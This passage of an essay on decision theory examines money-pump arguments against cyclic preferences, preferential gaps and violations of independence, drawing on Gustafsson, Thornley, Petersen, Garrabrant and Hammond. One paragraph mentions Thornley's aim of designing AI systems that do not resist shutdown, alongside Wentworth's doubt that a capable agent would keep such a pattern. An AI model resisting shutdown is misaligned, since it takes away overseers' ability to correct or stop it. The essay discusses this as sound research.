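It is less clear that this steering has to cost him money. In a footnote, Rabinowicz describes a pump against violations of α, which he credits to Bruno Verbeek and which works even if the agent's pairwise preferences are transitive. Suppose the dean first puts only A and C on the desk, and the candidate pays $20 to exchange A for C. The dean then puts out every contract and offers him $10 to take A back. The candidate finds A acceptable when choosing from the full menu, so he agrees, and ends up with his old contract and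 $10 less. But a resolute candidate who knew that both menus were coming would see that he could keep A without paying anything, and would not adopt a plan that ended this way. So violating α doesn't force him to lose money, although it does make him hard to describe and lets the dean steer him easily.

### How to choose when something beats every plan

So far the candidate has simply "settled on A", but it is not obvious how he could do that. The most natural rule, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, is to choose an option only if he prefers no other available option to it. When his preferences form a cycle, the rule excludes every option, so it gives a resolute candidate no plan to adopt.

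Rabinowicz calls a preference cycle vicious if no option is worthy of choice from the whole menu, and benign if at least one is, even though the agent would reject it in some pairwise choice. He concludes that resolve protects an agent only if its cycle is benign. McClennen in effect ruled out vicious cycles by requiring that any rational method of evaluation leave the agent with something acceptable on every menu.

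We therefore need a rule that permits at least one option in a cycle. Gustafsson uses Thomas Schwartz's Uncovered-Choice Rule. One option beats another if the agent strictly prefers it. An option Y covers X if Y beats X and everything on the menu that X beats. The rule permits an option exactly when nothing on the menu covers it.

To apply the rule we need the candidate's preference between A⁻ and C. He prefers C to A, so he plausibly prefers C to A with $20 missing. His preferences are then as follows:

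| Option | What it beats | What beats it | What covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A⁻, B | C | Nothing |
| A⁻ | B | A, C | A |
| B | C | A, A⁻ | Nothing |
| C | A, A⁻ | B | Nothing |

Only C beats A, but A beats B and C does not, so C doesn't cover A and the rule permits A. The rule also permits B, because B beats C and neither A nor A⁻ does. It permits C because C beats A, but B, the only option that beats C, does not. A beats both A⁻ and B, the only option that A⁻ beats, so A covers A⁻ and the rule excludes it. A candidate who follows the rule and keeps to his plan may end up with any of the three contracts, but he won't pay for the contract he already has.

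This result depends on the assumption about C. If he preferred A⁻ to C and C to A, A would no longer cover A⁻, and the rule would permit him to pay.

It also depends on the rule. In an earlier work, Schwartz proposed that an agent find a group of options that nothing outside it beats, make the group as small as possible, and choose anything in it. This sounds just as reasonable. But a group that contains A must also contain C, because C beats A. It must then contain B, because B beats C, and A⁻, because A⁻ beats B. Starting from any other option gives the same group of four, so the rule permits all of them, as *Money-Pump Arguments* notes. A resolute candidate who followed this rule could plan from the start to pay the dean $20, and then carry out the plan.

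Commitment alone therefore doesn't stop the pump. The candidate also needs a rule for choosing from a whole menu, and his pairwise preferences don't determine which rule to use. He prefers A to A⁻ and C to A. The first preference has to rule out A⁻ without the second ruling out A, but neither is marked as more important than the other.

His reasons for the preferences might. He is trading prestige against pay, and each contract is better than some other in one of these respects. A⁻ is the same job as A with $20 gone, so there is no trade-off between those two. It makes sense for him to rule out A⁻ as a waste of money but to be open to reconsidering the trade-offs when he sees all the contracts together. In an example from Rabinowicz, the reasons pick out a single option. Each extra walk across a lawn saves time and does no visible damage, so one more crossing is always better than one fewer,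 but a large number of crossings ruins the lawn and is worse than none. Someone choosing the number of crossings could stop just short of the point at which the damage, compared with an untouched lawn, outweighs the time saved. If they compared only that number with one more, they would still prefer one more.

A good rule isn't sufficient by itself either. Under the rule Gustafsson calls self-regulation, a candidate makes no commitments but avoids, where he can, any option that might lead him to an ending he would reject from the full menu. He therefore refuses the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump, because accepting it leads to A⁻. Gustafsson objects that the argument for paying at the first node applies to this candidate too, and he also constructs a pump that self-regulation doesn't block. In this pump, the candidate has a ticket with an equal chance of A, B or C. He can pay a small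 fee now to keep the ticket and receive no further offers. If he refuses, he draws a contract from the ticket, and the dean offers to replace it with the one he prefers to it, for a larger fee.

Whichever contract he draws, he will accept the trade he is then offered. Refusing the first fee therefore leaves him with the same equal chances of the three contracts and a larger fee to pay. Both outcomes he foresees are worse versions of the free ticket, so he pays the smaller fee. A resolute candidate can plan to refuse the first fee and then keep whatever contract he draws. He needs his commitment after the draw, when the free ticket is no longer available and he must choose between keeping his contract and trading it.

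### One choice from three contracts

If the difficulty lies in choosing from a whole menu, perhaps we can argue against cyclic preferences without any trades. *Money-Pump Arguments* traces one such argument to Gordon Tullock in 1964, according to which an agent with cyclic preferences would regret any choice from A, B and C. Gustafsson defended a version in 2013. If the candidate must take one of the three contracts, then whichever he takes, he could have had another that he prefers. No one is exploiting him, so he can't avoid the problem by foreseeing a scheme or resolving not to fall for it.

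In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) replies that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. We know from the candidate's preferences what he would take from each pair. To conclude that he must be dissatisfied with any choice from three, we have to assume that his pairwise preferences carry over to the larger menu. Levy points out that property α would justify this step. But a resolute agent with cyclic preferences already violates α, so it has no reason to grant the assumption.

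Levy borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He goes mountaineering rather than stay at home because staying would seem cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome, which seems cultured rather than cowardly. One could object that Maurice's preferences aren't cyclic, because staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Levy accepts that this may be right about Maurice, but also that we can't explain away every cycle like this, or the demand for acyclic preferences would rule nothing out.

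So he turns to an agent who must treat C-rather-than-A and C-rather-than-B as equivalent, and who therefore has a genuine cycle. He claims that this agent may still regard C differently when both A and B are available, and so may choose A without regret. This is less convincing than the example of Maurice. If the value of C doesn't depend on which single alternative the agent turned down, we need a reason why turning down both should change it. The dean's candidate might have such a reason, since seeing all three contracts could change how he weighs prestige against pay, but an agent whose cycle has no such background might not.

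A choice from the whole menu may also be unstable. Rabinowicz reports a suggestion by Howard Sobel that an option can lose its appeal as the agent becomes convinced that it will choose that option. If the candidate leans towards A and begins to take it for granted, C, which he prefers to A when he compares the two, starts to look more attractive. If he turns to C, B may start to look more attractive in the same way. A candidate who uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule can answer that he picked one of the acceptable contracts, and that it didn't have to be the one that looked best at the moment of decision.

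This answer suggests a more general reply to the single-choice argument. The VNM theorem assumes a ranking of all lotteries, but an agent that makes one overall choice of policy needs only one policy it can accept. It doesn't have to rank the others or find a policy that would win every pairwise comparison. The candidate can admit that he took A and prefers C to A, meaning that he would take C if those were the only two contracts on the desk. That preference is a reason to regret taking A only if a preference between two options should settle every choice in which both are available. If an agent believes its own cyclic preferences should settle its choices in this way, its cycle is vicious, and resolve can't help because the agent has no acceptable plan to carry out.

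## Incomplete preferences: the plan as a tie-breaker

The dean's candidate can keep his contract without paying only if he refuses an assistant professorship that he prefers to it. An agent whose preferences are incomplete rather than cyclic can avoid its money pumps without refusing an option it prefers, because its plan only has to settle choices that its preferences leave open.

Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B), where the agent prefers neither. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it may still have no preference after the dollar is added. It then has what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and it violates completeness. Gustafsson needs this insensitivity to small changes to give the axiom any practical content, because relabelling all of an expected-utility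 maximiser's indifference as gaps would not make it any easier to exploit.

### Buying back the egg

Let A⁻ be the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A⁻ and has no preference between B and either of them. It holds the egg and knows that it will get two offers. It can first swap the egg for the album, and if it does, it can then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump. An agent that accepts both offers ends up with A⁻, although it could have kept A.

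The agent's preferences permit both trades, since it doesn't prefer the egg to the album or the album to A⁻, but they don't require either. The agent could also keep the egg at the start, or stop once it has the album. The pump is therefore "non-forcing", and a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up only exchanging an album for an egg.

Gustafsson also thinks that a careful agent would refuse the first offer. Accepting it can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg, and it may lead to A⁻. On this principle of precaution the agent escapes, so he constructs another tree, the Precaution Money Pump, in which the agent's caution is what makes it pay. The agent again starts with the egg. It knows that there are four offers, and that accepting any of them ends the matter:

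| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, having paid $1 (A⁻) | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | The egg, having paid $2 (A⁻⁻) | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | The album, for nothing (B) | It gets offer 4 |
| 4 | The album, having paid $1 (B⁻) | It keeps the egg, for nothing (A) |

Suppose that none of these small payments would give the agent a preference between the egg and the album, and work back from the last offer. At offer 4 the agent might do either thing. If it refused offer 3, it could therefore end up with B⁻, which is worse than B, and could not end up with anything it prefers to B, so it would accept offer 3. At offer 2 it is effectively choosing between A⁻⁻ and B, and again it might do either. If it refused offer 1, it could therefore end up with A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, and could not end up with anything it prefers to A⁻. So it accepts offer 1, paying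 a dollar for an egg it already had because it might otherwise end up paying two.

The argument shares most of the premises of the pump against cycles, including separability. It also assumes that the four-offer situation is possible. The remaining premises concern gaps and caution:

- A gap survives some small worsening of at least one of the two options. Gustafsson treats this as part of what he means by a gap.
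- If a gap survives some worsening of one option, it also survives some worsening of the other.
- Giving up an option and then choosing a souring of it, as in the two-offer pump, is an irrational sequence of choices.
- If a sequence is irrational although the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

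Together with separability, the last three yield the principle of precaution. Suppose the agent makes both trades in the two-offer pump. The sequence is irrational, so one of the trades is irrational. By separability it can't be the second, because at that point the agent is only comparing A⁻ with B and prefers neither. So the first trade is irrational. Whether it is irrational can't depend on what the agent does next, so it would be irrational even if the agent then kept the album.

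### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's answer is the rule mentioned earlier, that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the two-offer pump, an agent that has given up the egg for the album can't then take A⁻, which is worse than the egg, so it keeps the album.

The rule also works in the Precaution Money Pump. By offer 4 the agent has already turned down the album when it was free, so it won't pay a dollar for it. By offer 2 it has turned down the egg at $1, so it won't pay $2. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to either the album or the egg, free. Neither is worse than A⁻, and the free egg is better, so the same caution that made the agent pay now leads it to refuse offer 1.

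The same rule applies to the dean's candidate in the Upfront Money Pump. He refuses to pay $20 to keep A. He must then refuse B, because he prefers A⁻ to B. After refusing B, he must refuse C, because he prefers B to C. He keeps his contract and his money, but at the last step the rule requires him to keep A even though he prefers C.

The rule can't make an agent act against a strict preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the tree and it looks ahead. Thornley proves this by supposing that the agent passes up X and then must choose between Y and Z, where the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. Choosing Z would go against a strict preference only if Z were worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X. Both options left after passing up X would be worse than X, so an agent with foresight would not have passed it up. The argument extends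 to longer trees. When the agent has preferential gaps, its past choices therefore only break ties.

Gillen asked Thornley why acting against a preference should count as a drawback, since a resolute agent with cyclic preferences doesn't lose any money either. It isn't a drawback as far as avoiding exploitation is concerned, but it does affect the reasons the two agents can give for their choices. The candidate has to explain why he keeps a contract when he could exchange it for one he prefers, while the agent with the album has no such choice to explain.

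### Is the egg a sunk cost?

Gustafsson uses the name "Conservative Approach" for this restrained form of resoluteness, in which a plan settles only what the agent's preferences leave open. It still conflicts with separability if the plan is supposed to make A⁻ an irrational choice. He argues that once the agent has swapped the egg for the album, the free egg is gone, and the fact that the agent could have kept it is a sunk cost. He also sees no reason why the agent, at the second offer, should care whether its first choice was rational. He is therefore unpersuaded by the idea that the agent should assume its first trade was rational and infer that it must now keep the album, since buying back the egg would make that trade a mistake.

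This objection has less force here than against the candidate, whose plan has to override a reason he has now, namely that he prefers C. The agent with the album has no preference between its options, so its plan has none to override. It has to do something, and consulting a list of what it has refused is at least as sensible as tossing a coin. This doesn't violate separability, because keeping the album and buying the egg are both rational under that principle, and the agent does one of them.

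Separability rules out the claim that buying the egg would be irrational. Gustafsson needs only this, because his principle of precaution depends on what the agent could rationally do later, however unlikely it is to do it. He accepts that the agent should be just as cautious if it is certain which way it will break the tie. In the four-offer pump, such an agent would have to pay a dollar to avoid a two-dollar purchase that it is certain it won't make, which is hard to believe. An agent that knows its own habits has better reason to reject one of the premises behind precaution than to form a preference between the egg and the album.

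### Petersen's theorems

The Caprice Rule compares definite options, but an agent may have to choose between plans whose results depend on chance. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen states a rule that covers both. He starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under this rule, the agent first strikes out every option that is worse than another on the menu. It then strikes out any remaining option if it is indifferent between that option and one it has already struck out.

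Petersen adds a look backwards and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. At any node, the agent may follow a plan if two conditions hold:

1. The plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
2. No plan that was available earlier was better than it.

At the second offer in the two-offer pump, A⁻ meets condition 1 because the agent doesn't prefer B to A⁻, but it fails condition 2 because the agent could have kept A.

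The theorems assume that no chain of weak preferences containing a strict preference leads from an option back to itself. The dean's candidate violates this condition, called Suzumura consistency, but the agent with the egg satisfies it. Petersen proves that, in trees without chance nodes, the outcomes an agent can reach by following his rule are exactly those that are strongly maximal on the whole menu. The agent therefore never ends up with something worse than another outcome it could have had, and it never has cause to abandon its plan. This holds even for a naive agent, which makes a new plan at every node. It does not need resolve, because it also remembers the plans it has lost. The naive candidate of the first section paid the dean because he compared only the plans he had left.

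When there are chance nodes, the result for naive agents holds only if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The result for agents that reason backwards holds without this assumption but still requires condition 2. Petersen gives a case where an agent that reasons backwards using ordinary Strong Maximality ends up with a loss. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents, because they never carry out a plan that was worse from an earlier standpoint.

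Under Condition 2, what the agent may do at a node depends on parts of the tree it can no longer reach, which violates separability. The theorems show that if an agent ignores the objection that the egg is a sunk cost, it can avoid every pump, including the non-forcing ones, without ever choosing against its preferences, but they don't show that the objection is wrong.

### One ranking for each run

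Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album and stops. Its policy is optimal in that tree if u(B) = 2, u(A) = 1 and u(A⁻) = 0. Unlike the utilities that fitted the dean's candidate, these are consistent with all the agent's preferences.

Stand-alone choices are harder to fit with a utility function. Let A⁺ be the egg with an extra dollar. The agent reliably takes A⁺ over A, but picks at random between B and either of them. If picking at random means the options have equal utility, no utility function fits these choices, for the same reason as with the free trades.

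A commenter asked for a decision tree in which no complete ranking could predict the agent's choices, and Petersen replied with a version that uses menus of three. From A⁺, A and B, the agent takes A⁺ or B. A complete ranking can predict this if it treats A⁺ and B as equal. The second menu is A⁺, B and B⁺, where B⁺ is the album plus a dollar. Since B⁺ is better than B, and the ranking treats B and A⁺ as equal, it predicts that the agent will always take B⁺. But the agent sometimes takes A⁺. An account that keeps the preferential gap predicts both patterns.

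One could reply that random choice needn't mean equal utility, because the agent might draw a new utility function before each choice, ranking the album above the egg on some occasions and below it on others. It would then maximise some utility function every time, but no single function would describe its choices across trees. If it instead had a fixed habit of taking albums, one ranking could fit all these choices, and we could learn of the gap only from the agent's own description of its preferences. The Caprice Rule allows such a habit. So whether one utility function can represent a planner with incomplete preferences across trees depends on how the planner breaks ties that no earlier refusal has settled.

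Thornley has another test, which doesn't rely on random choice. An agent with a gap can refuse to pay to move probability from A to B or from B to A, and can also refuse to pay to move it between A and B⁺. Indifference between A and B would explain the first pair of refusals. But then the agent would prefer B⁺ to A, and a utility maximiser with that preference would pay some small enough amount to move probability from A to B⁺. If the agent refuses to pay any amount, however small, no utility function fits its choices.

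Two recent papers bear on how much such tests can establish. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) identify three related arguments for incompleteness based on small changes to options, and derive the rationality conditions under which each works. Inferring a gap from choices therefore requires assumptions about how the agent chooses. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) ask how to test for incomplete preferences when the observer can't select the menus. They find that the test becomes computationally hard without completeness, so an observer with a limited record of choices may be unable to tell whether an agent's preferences have gaps.

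### Would the agent gain by completing its preferences?

John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different reason to close gaps, which doesn't depend on separability. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of the first two. The agent with the egg is an example, and so are the two friends with the pizza, who both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about anchovy.

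Adding a chance event shows how such a pair might gain from an agreement. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they start with mushroom and may swap it for anchovy, or start with anchovy and may swap it for pepperoni. The friend who dislikes anchovy vetoes the first swap and the friend who loves it vetoes the second, so they have an even chance of mushroom or anchovy. If they agree beforehand to allow both swaps, they have an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni instead. Both friends are better off because pepperoni has replaced mushroom. They also now act as though the pair had a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

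John Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system whose choices are not dominated must, with probability 1, end up with preferences that are not strongly incomplete, because otherwise it could improve its contract. A planner can get the same gain without a contract. If the pair of friends compares whole policies, it prefers allowing both swaps to vetoing both, because each friend does, even though the pair has no preference about either swap alone. Petersen made this point in reply to Wentworth, saying that his own theorems rule out any other sequence of actions that would predictably make the agent better off by its own lights. Another commenter answered that the only reason the agent can't improve its position is that its plan already includes the trade between the two friends.

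Both sides can accept a mathematical description of what happens within the tree. Suppose the agent has a list of utility functions u₁, …, uₖ, and prefers one lottery to another when every function on the list gives it at least as high an expected utility and some function gives it a higher one. The pair has two functions, one for each friend. If the tree is finite and the agent can randomise freely between policies, the expected utilities it can obtain form a convex polytope. For any policy that no other policy beats, there are then positive weights w₁, …, wₖ such that the policy maximises the expectation of

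w₁u₁ + … + wₖuₖ.

This is an ordinary utility function. It has the same role here as the local utility function had for smooth violations of independence, and it too may change from one decision tree to the next.

For the friends, let the anchovy lover assign 2 to anchovy, 1 to pepperoni and 0 to mushroom, and let the other assign 2 to pepperoni, 1 to mushroom and 0 to anchovy. These are the four policies without randomising:

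| Policy | Anchovy lover | Other friend | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto both swaps | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Allow both | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Allow only mushroom to anchovy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Allow only anchovy to pepperoni | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

With equal weights, allowing both swaps ranks first. But the last two policies are also undominated, and each would rank first if one friend had enough extra weight. So the argument doesn't single out a ranking that the pair ought to adopt. John Wentworth and Lorell leave open which preferences the system will end up with. Since the pair can pick any of the three undominated policies without changing its preferences, it doesn't need to keep the same weights for its next pizza.

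Free randomisation matters here too. Suppose the friends must choose between ham, olives and plain cheese. One assigns utility 1 to ham and 0 to olives, the other assigns 1 to olives and 0 to ham, and both assign 0.4 to cheese. If they have no coin, cheese is undominated and they may settle on it. But both would prefer a coin toss between ham and olives, worth 0.5 to each, to cheese. A utility function that ranks cheese first fits their choice but contradicts this shared preference, and no weighted sum of their utilities ranks cheese first.

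### Do the gaps close over time?

Even if the agent never revises its preferences, its plans might gradually make them irrelevant. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. Wentworth, commenting on the theorems, argued that it happens all at once, when the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start. From then on, the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. In his view, these preferences are complete even though we can't tell in advance what they will be.

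Petersen answers by distinguishing what an agent may do, must do and actually does. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule with a bale of hay and a bucket of water at equal distances in different directions. The mule can't compare the two. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will arrive there, but we can't conclude that it prefers hay, because on another day it might walk to the water.

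This works if each day is a new tree. But an agent's whole life might be one tree, and then earlier choices can constrain later ones, as in an example that Petersen gives in the comments. Put in terms of eggs and albums, the agent first picks between an egg and an album with a dollar, then between an egg with a dollar and an album, and it keeps both things it picks:

| First pick | Second pick | What it has at the end |
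|---|---|---|
| Egg | Egg and $1 | Two eggs and $1 |
| Egg | Album | An egg and an album |
| Album and $1 | Egg and $1 | An egg, an album and $2 |
| Album and $1 | Album | Two albums and $1 |

An agent that picked at random each time could end up with the second row, which is the same as the third row but with $2 less. A planner avoids that row and may choose any of the others. So if it took the egg first, its plan now requires it to take the egg and a dollar rather than the album, although its preferences would allow either in a stand-alone choice.

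But the agent hasn't closed every gap. The Caprice Rule forbids only options that are *worse* than something the agent has refused. An agent that turned down an egg and a dollar will not later accept an egg alone, but it may still accept an egg and a dollar. However many choices it has made, it can still choose the best options of each kind. Petersen proves results of this sort for agents that discover choices they had not foreseen, in trees without chance nodes. If the new choices bring no new outcomes, no gap closes. If they do, he sorts outcomes into classes so that two outcomes are comparable only when they belong to the same class. The agent's choice then stays arbitrary between at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

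Such classes exist only if comparability is transitive, and for many ordinary gaps it isn't. The agent can't compare the egg with the album, but it would presumably prefer the egg and a million dollars to the album. The egg and a million dollars is then comparable with both the egg and the album, though they aren't comparable with each other. The bound therefore doesn't apply to this agent, but a weaker result of Petersen's does. Choice stays arbitrary between available outcomes that are incomparable with each other, provided that the agent doesn't prefer any other outcome to them. If larger sums of money keep becoming available, few outcomes will meet that condition for long.

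Another commenter asked Petersen what the gaps are for, since if we can always explain a decision afterwards as the work of an agent with complete preferences, we could simply build that agent. This objection is fair for a single decision but not for a pattern of refusals to pay in either direction, which no agent with complete preferences can reproduce. Thornley wants that pattern because he hopes to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down. Wentworth agreed that the pattern would reveal a gap that no standard expected-utility maximiser could have, but he doubted that a capable agent following Petersen's rule would keep to it in a rich environment. Petersen had not yet worked out formally how his rule would combine with the rest of Thornley's design.

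## Violating independence: the couple who may move to California

Scott Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who together form one agent that violates only independence. Unlike the dean's candidate, whose preferences are cyclic, and the agent with the egg, whose preferences have gaps, the couple can compare any two lotteries, and their ranking is transitive and continuous. If such an agent ranks lotteries smoothly and can randomise freely, some utility function fits whatever policy it chooses in a given tree. We can work out that function for the couple and see what happens to it when the tree gets larger.

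### Where to live if the job falls through

Alice and Bob are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But they think there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job in California. California would be far better for Bob than either city and about as good for Alice as Boston, so they will go if he gets the offer. They decide now that if he doesn't, they will live in Atlanta. Bob already does very well in the more likely case, so they think it fair for Alice to get her way in the other.

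The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but when they have an 80% chance of moving to California, they prefer Atlanta to Boston as the fallback. This violates independence, because the two plans differ only in the fallback city.

Garrabrant calls such preferences geometrically rational. A geometrically rational agent may have several utility functions, each with a weight, and it evaluates a lottery by taking the weighted geometric mean of the lottery's expected utilities under those functions. If all the weight is on one function, this is ordinary expected utility. With two equally weighted functions, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so the couple ranks lotteries by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* builds such an agent from simpler pieces.

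Garrabrant gives no utilities for the three places, but these invented ones fit his story:

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Boston beats Atlanta by 6 to 3. For the plans, we calculate each partner's expectation first and multiply afterwards:

| Plan | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation | Product |
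|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

The product depends on proportional gains and losses. When California is possible, changing the fallback from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's expected utility by a tenth and lowers Bob's by less than a twentieth. When California is not possible, moving from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's utility by half but lowers Bob's by two-thirds.

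A couple that added their expected utilities would prefer Boston in both cases, by 5 to 4 and by 10.6 to 10.4, and would satisfy independence. Multiplying also makes the couple's choice depend on where each scale has its zero point. If we added 10 to all of Bob's utilities, his own preferences would stay the same, but the couple would now choose Atlanta over Boston.

Garrabrant assumes that Alice and Bob can't compensate each other efficiently, and he chose a large decision for that reason. If they could, they might do better to move to Boston if the job falls through and have Bob compensate Alice. Garrabrant agrees that if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities at that rate and settle up afterwards. So the example needs something that the partners can't easily divide or compensate each other for, like the mother's single treat.

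### Paying to keep Atlanta

*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a pump for agents who rank two options one way on their own and the other way inside a mixture. Gustafsson calls it the Independence Money Pump. In the couple's version, they start with the plan of going to California if Bob gets the job and to Atlanta otherwise, and they know that two offers are coming:

1. Before they hear about the job, they may pay a small fee to make Atlanta their final fallback.
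2. If they haven't paid and Bob doesn't get the job, they may exchange Atlanta for Boston at no charge.

Suppose that the fee lowers each partner's utility by 0.05 wherever they end up living. They have three policies:

| Policy | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the fee, then keep Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| Pay the fee | 2.15 | 8.15 | 17.52 |
| Refuse the fee, then exchange Atlanta for Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

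A sophisticated couple works backwards. If the job fell through, they would choose Boston over Atlanta. Refusing to pay the fee therefore leads to the policy in the last row, and they prefer paying to that. After paying, they live in the same place in every event as they would under the policy in the first row, but they have lost the fee. With these utilities, they would pay any fee that reduced each one's utility by less than about 0.08.

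This argument has fewer premises than Gustafsson's argument against preferential gaps. It needs separability but no principle of precaution, because the couple strictly prefers one option at each node. It also assumes very little about the couple's future rationality, because paying the fee ends their choices.

The argument covers only a strict reversal, but independence also rules out milder violations. Suppose the couple strictly preferred Boston to Atlanta but was indifferent between the two as fallbacks. Gustafsson makes Boston slightly worse, by so little that they still prefer it to Atlanta. A plan with this worse Boston as the fallback is then worse than the plan with the original Boston. By transitivity, it is also worse than the plan with Atlanta, which gives a strict reversal. The full argument for the version of independence in the VNM theorem also uses completeness. A planner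 who avoided the earlier money pumps while keeping incomplete or cyclic preferences has no reason to accept either assumption.

An updateless couple ranks the three policies using its initial probabilities and adopts the one in the first row. It refuses the fee. If the job falls through, it also refuses to switch to Boston, even though the switch is free and the couple would choose Boston if it had only ever been choosing between those two cities. Alice and Bob keep the fallback because it was part of the best policy, which was best partly because of what it gave Bob if the job came through.

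A resolute couple that chose the same policy at the start does the same. But the two couples choose differently in a variant of Garrabrant's example. Bob gets the offer, the couple decides on California without discussing other cities, and the offer disappears overnight, so they consider Atlanta and Boston for the first time. A resolute couple has no earlier fallback to keep to and would choose Boston. Garrabrant's couple works out which fallback they would have chosen if they had considered the question in advance, and moves to Atlanta.

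*On The Independence Axiom*, which defends dropping the axiom, describes a pump in which the exploiter charges the agent for changing its plan before a coin toss and again for changing back afterwards. The essay claims that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps too, since they never make a plan that they will abandon. This is true of the pump it describes, but not of Gustafsson's, in which the sophisticated couple pays because they foresee what they would do.

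*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray 2013) gives a similar case with unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds, so it prefers a bet that pays 100 on red to the same bet on black or the same bet on yellow. But if a fair coin decides between black and yellow, the chance of winning is one third whatever the proportions. The agent can commit now to betting on black if the coin lands heads and yellow if it lands tails, and receive a small sure bonus. Or it can wait for the toss, then choose between a bet on red with no bonus and a bet on the colour the coin selected with twice the bonus. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would choose red after either result, so it commits now and takes the smaller bonus. If it had waited and then bet on the selected colour, it would have won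 in exactly the same cases and received the larger bonus.

Jaffray also shows that a weaker commitment is enough to avoid paying. Under what he calls justifiable choice, the agent refuses an action only if every strategy containing it is dominated. One strategy dominates another if its outcome is never worse and sometimes better. Otherwise the agent chooses as it likes at each node, looking ahead. If we count a policy of the couple's as dominated when another gives them the same cities for less money, this rule stops them from paying the fee. It doesn't stop them from exchanging Atlanta for Boston later, so they end up with the policy in the last row of the table. They avoid the pump, but by their own initial ranking this policy scores 17.2, which is less than the 17.52 they would have got by paying. To get 18.04 without paying, they must keep Atlanta when they could have Boston.

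Justifiable choice isn't fully reliable even as protection against waste. Jaffray constructs a tree in which every action belongs to some undominated strategy, but the agent chooses actions from different undominated strategies at different nodes, and the resulting strategy is dominated.

### Hammond's theorem and the premise the couple drops

*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond 1988) gives the best-known argument from sequential choice to independence. Its theorem is usually summarised this way: an agent who follows its plans and obeys separability must satisfy independence.

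Suppose the couple hear about the job before they choose a fallback. If Bob doesn't get it, they have to choose between Atlanta and Boston. Separability requires them to choose as they would in a stand-alone choice, so they take Boston. If they always carry out the plan they preferred at the start, that plan must have been California with Boston as the fallback. Now suppose they have to sign a contract for one fallback before hearing about the job. The contracts offer the same two lotteries as the plans did, so if the shape of the tree doesn't matter to them, they must prefer the contract with Boston. Under these conditions, anyone who prefers Boston to Atlanta must also prefer it as a fallback. The same reasoning works for any three lotteries and any probability, which gives us independence.

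The claim that the shape of the tree doesn't matter is also a premise, though authors sometimes leave it unstated. *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* calls it Plan Reduction and reports that McClennen questions both it and separability. The couple accepts Plan Reduction, since they judge a plan only by the probabilities it gives to the three places.

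Hammond's labels can be confusing. Grilo's (2026) forum post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, named after Hammond's paper, sets out the premises in an AI-written summary that Hammond approved. Hammond uses "consequentialism" for the principle that if two trees make the same consequences available, the agent's choices must lead to the same consequences in both, whatever the trees' shapes. His "consistency" is separability, the requirement that the agent treat the rest of a tree as a problem in its own right. He also assumes that the agent's rule covers every possible finite tree and always permits at least one option. An agent meets these conditions exactly when its behaviour fits rankings that are complete, transitive and independent. If the permitted choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximises expected utility.

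We can now say which premise each kind of couple gives up:

| Couple | Fallback if they sign before the news | Fallback if they choose after the news | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Atlanta | Boston | Carrying out the plan they prefer |
| Updateless | Atlanta | Atlanta | Separability |
| Adds their expectations | Boston | Boston | Nothing |

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, and McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, argued for giving up separability. McClennen shows that conditions on dynamic choice that each look plausible imply both independence and a ranking of options. He then argues that these conditions can conflict, and that once we weaken them to remove the conflict, they no longer support the usual theory.

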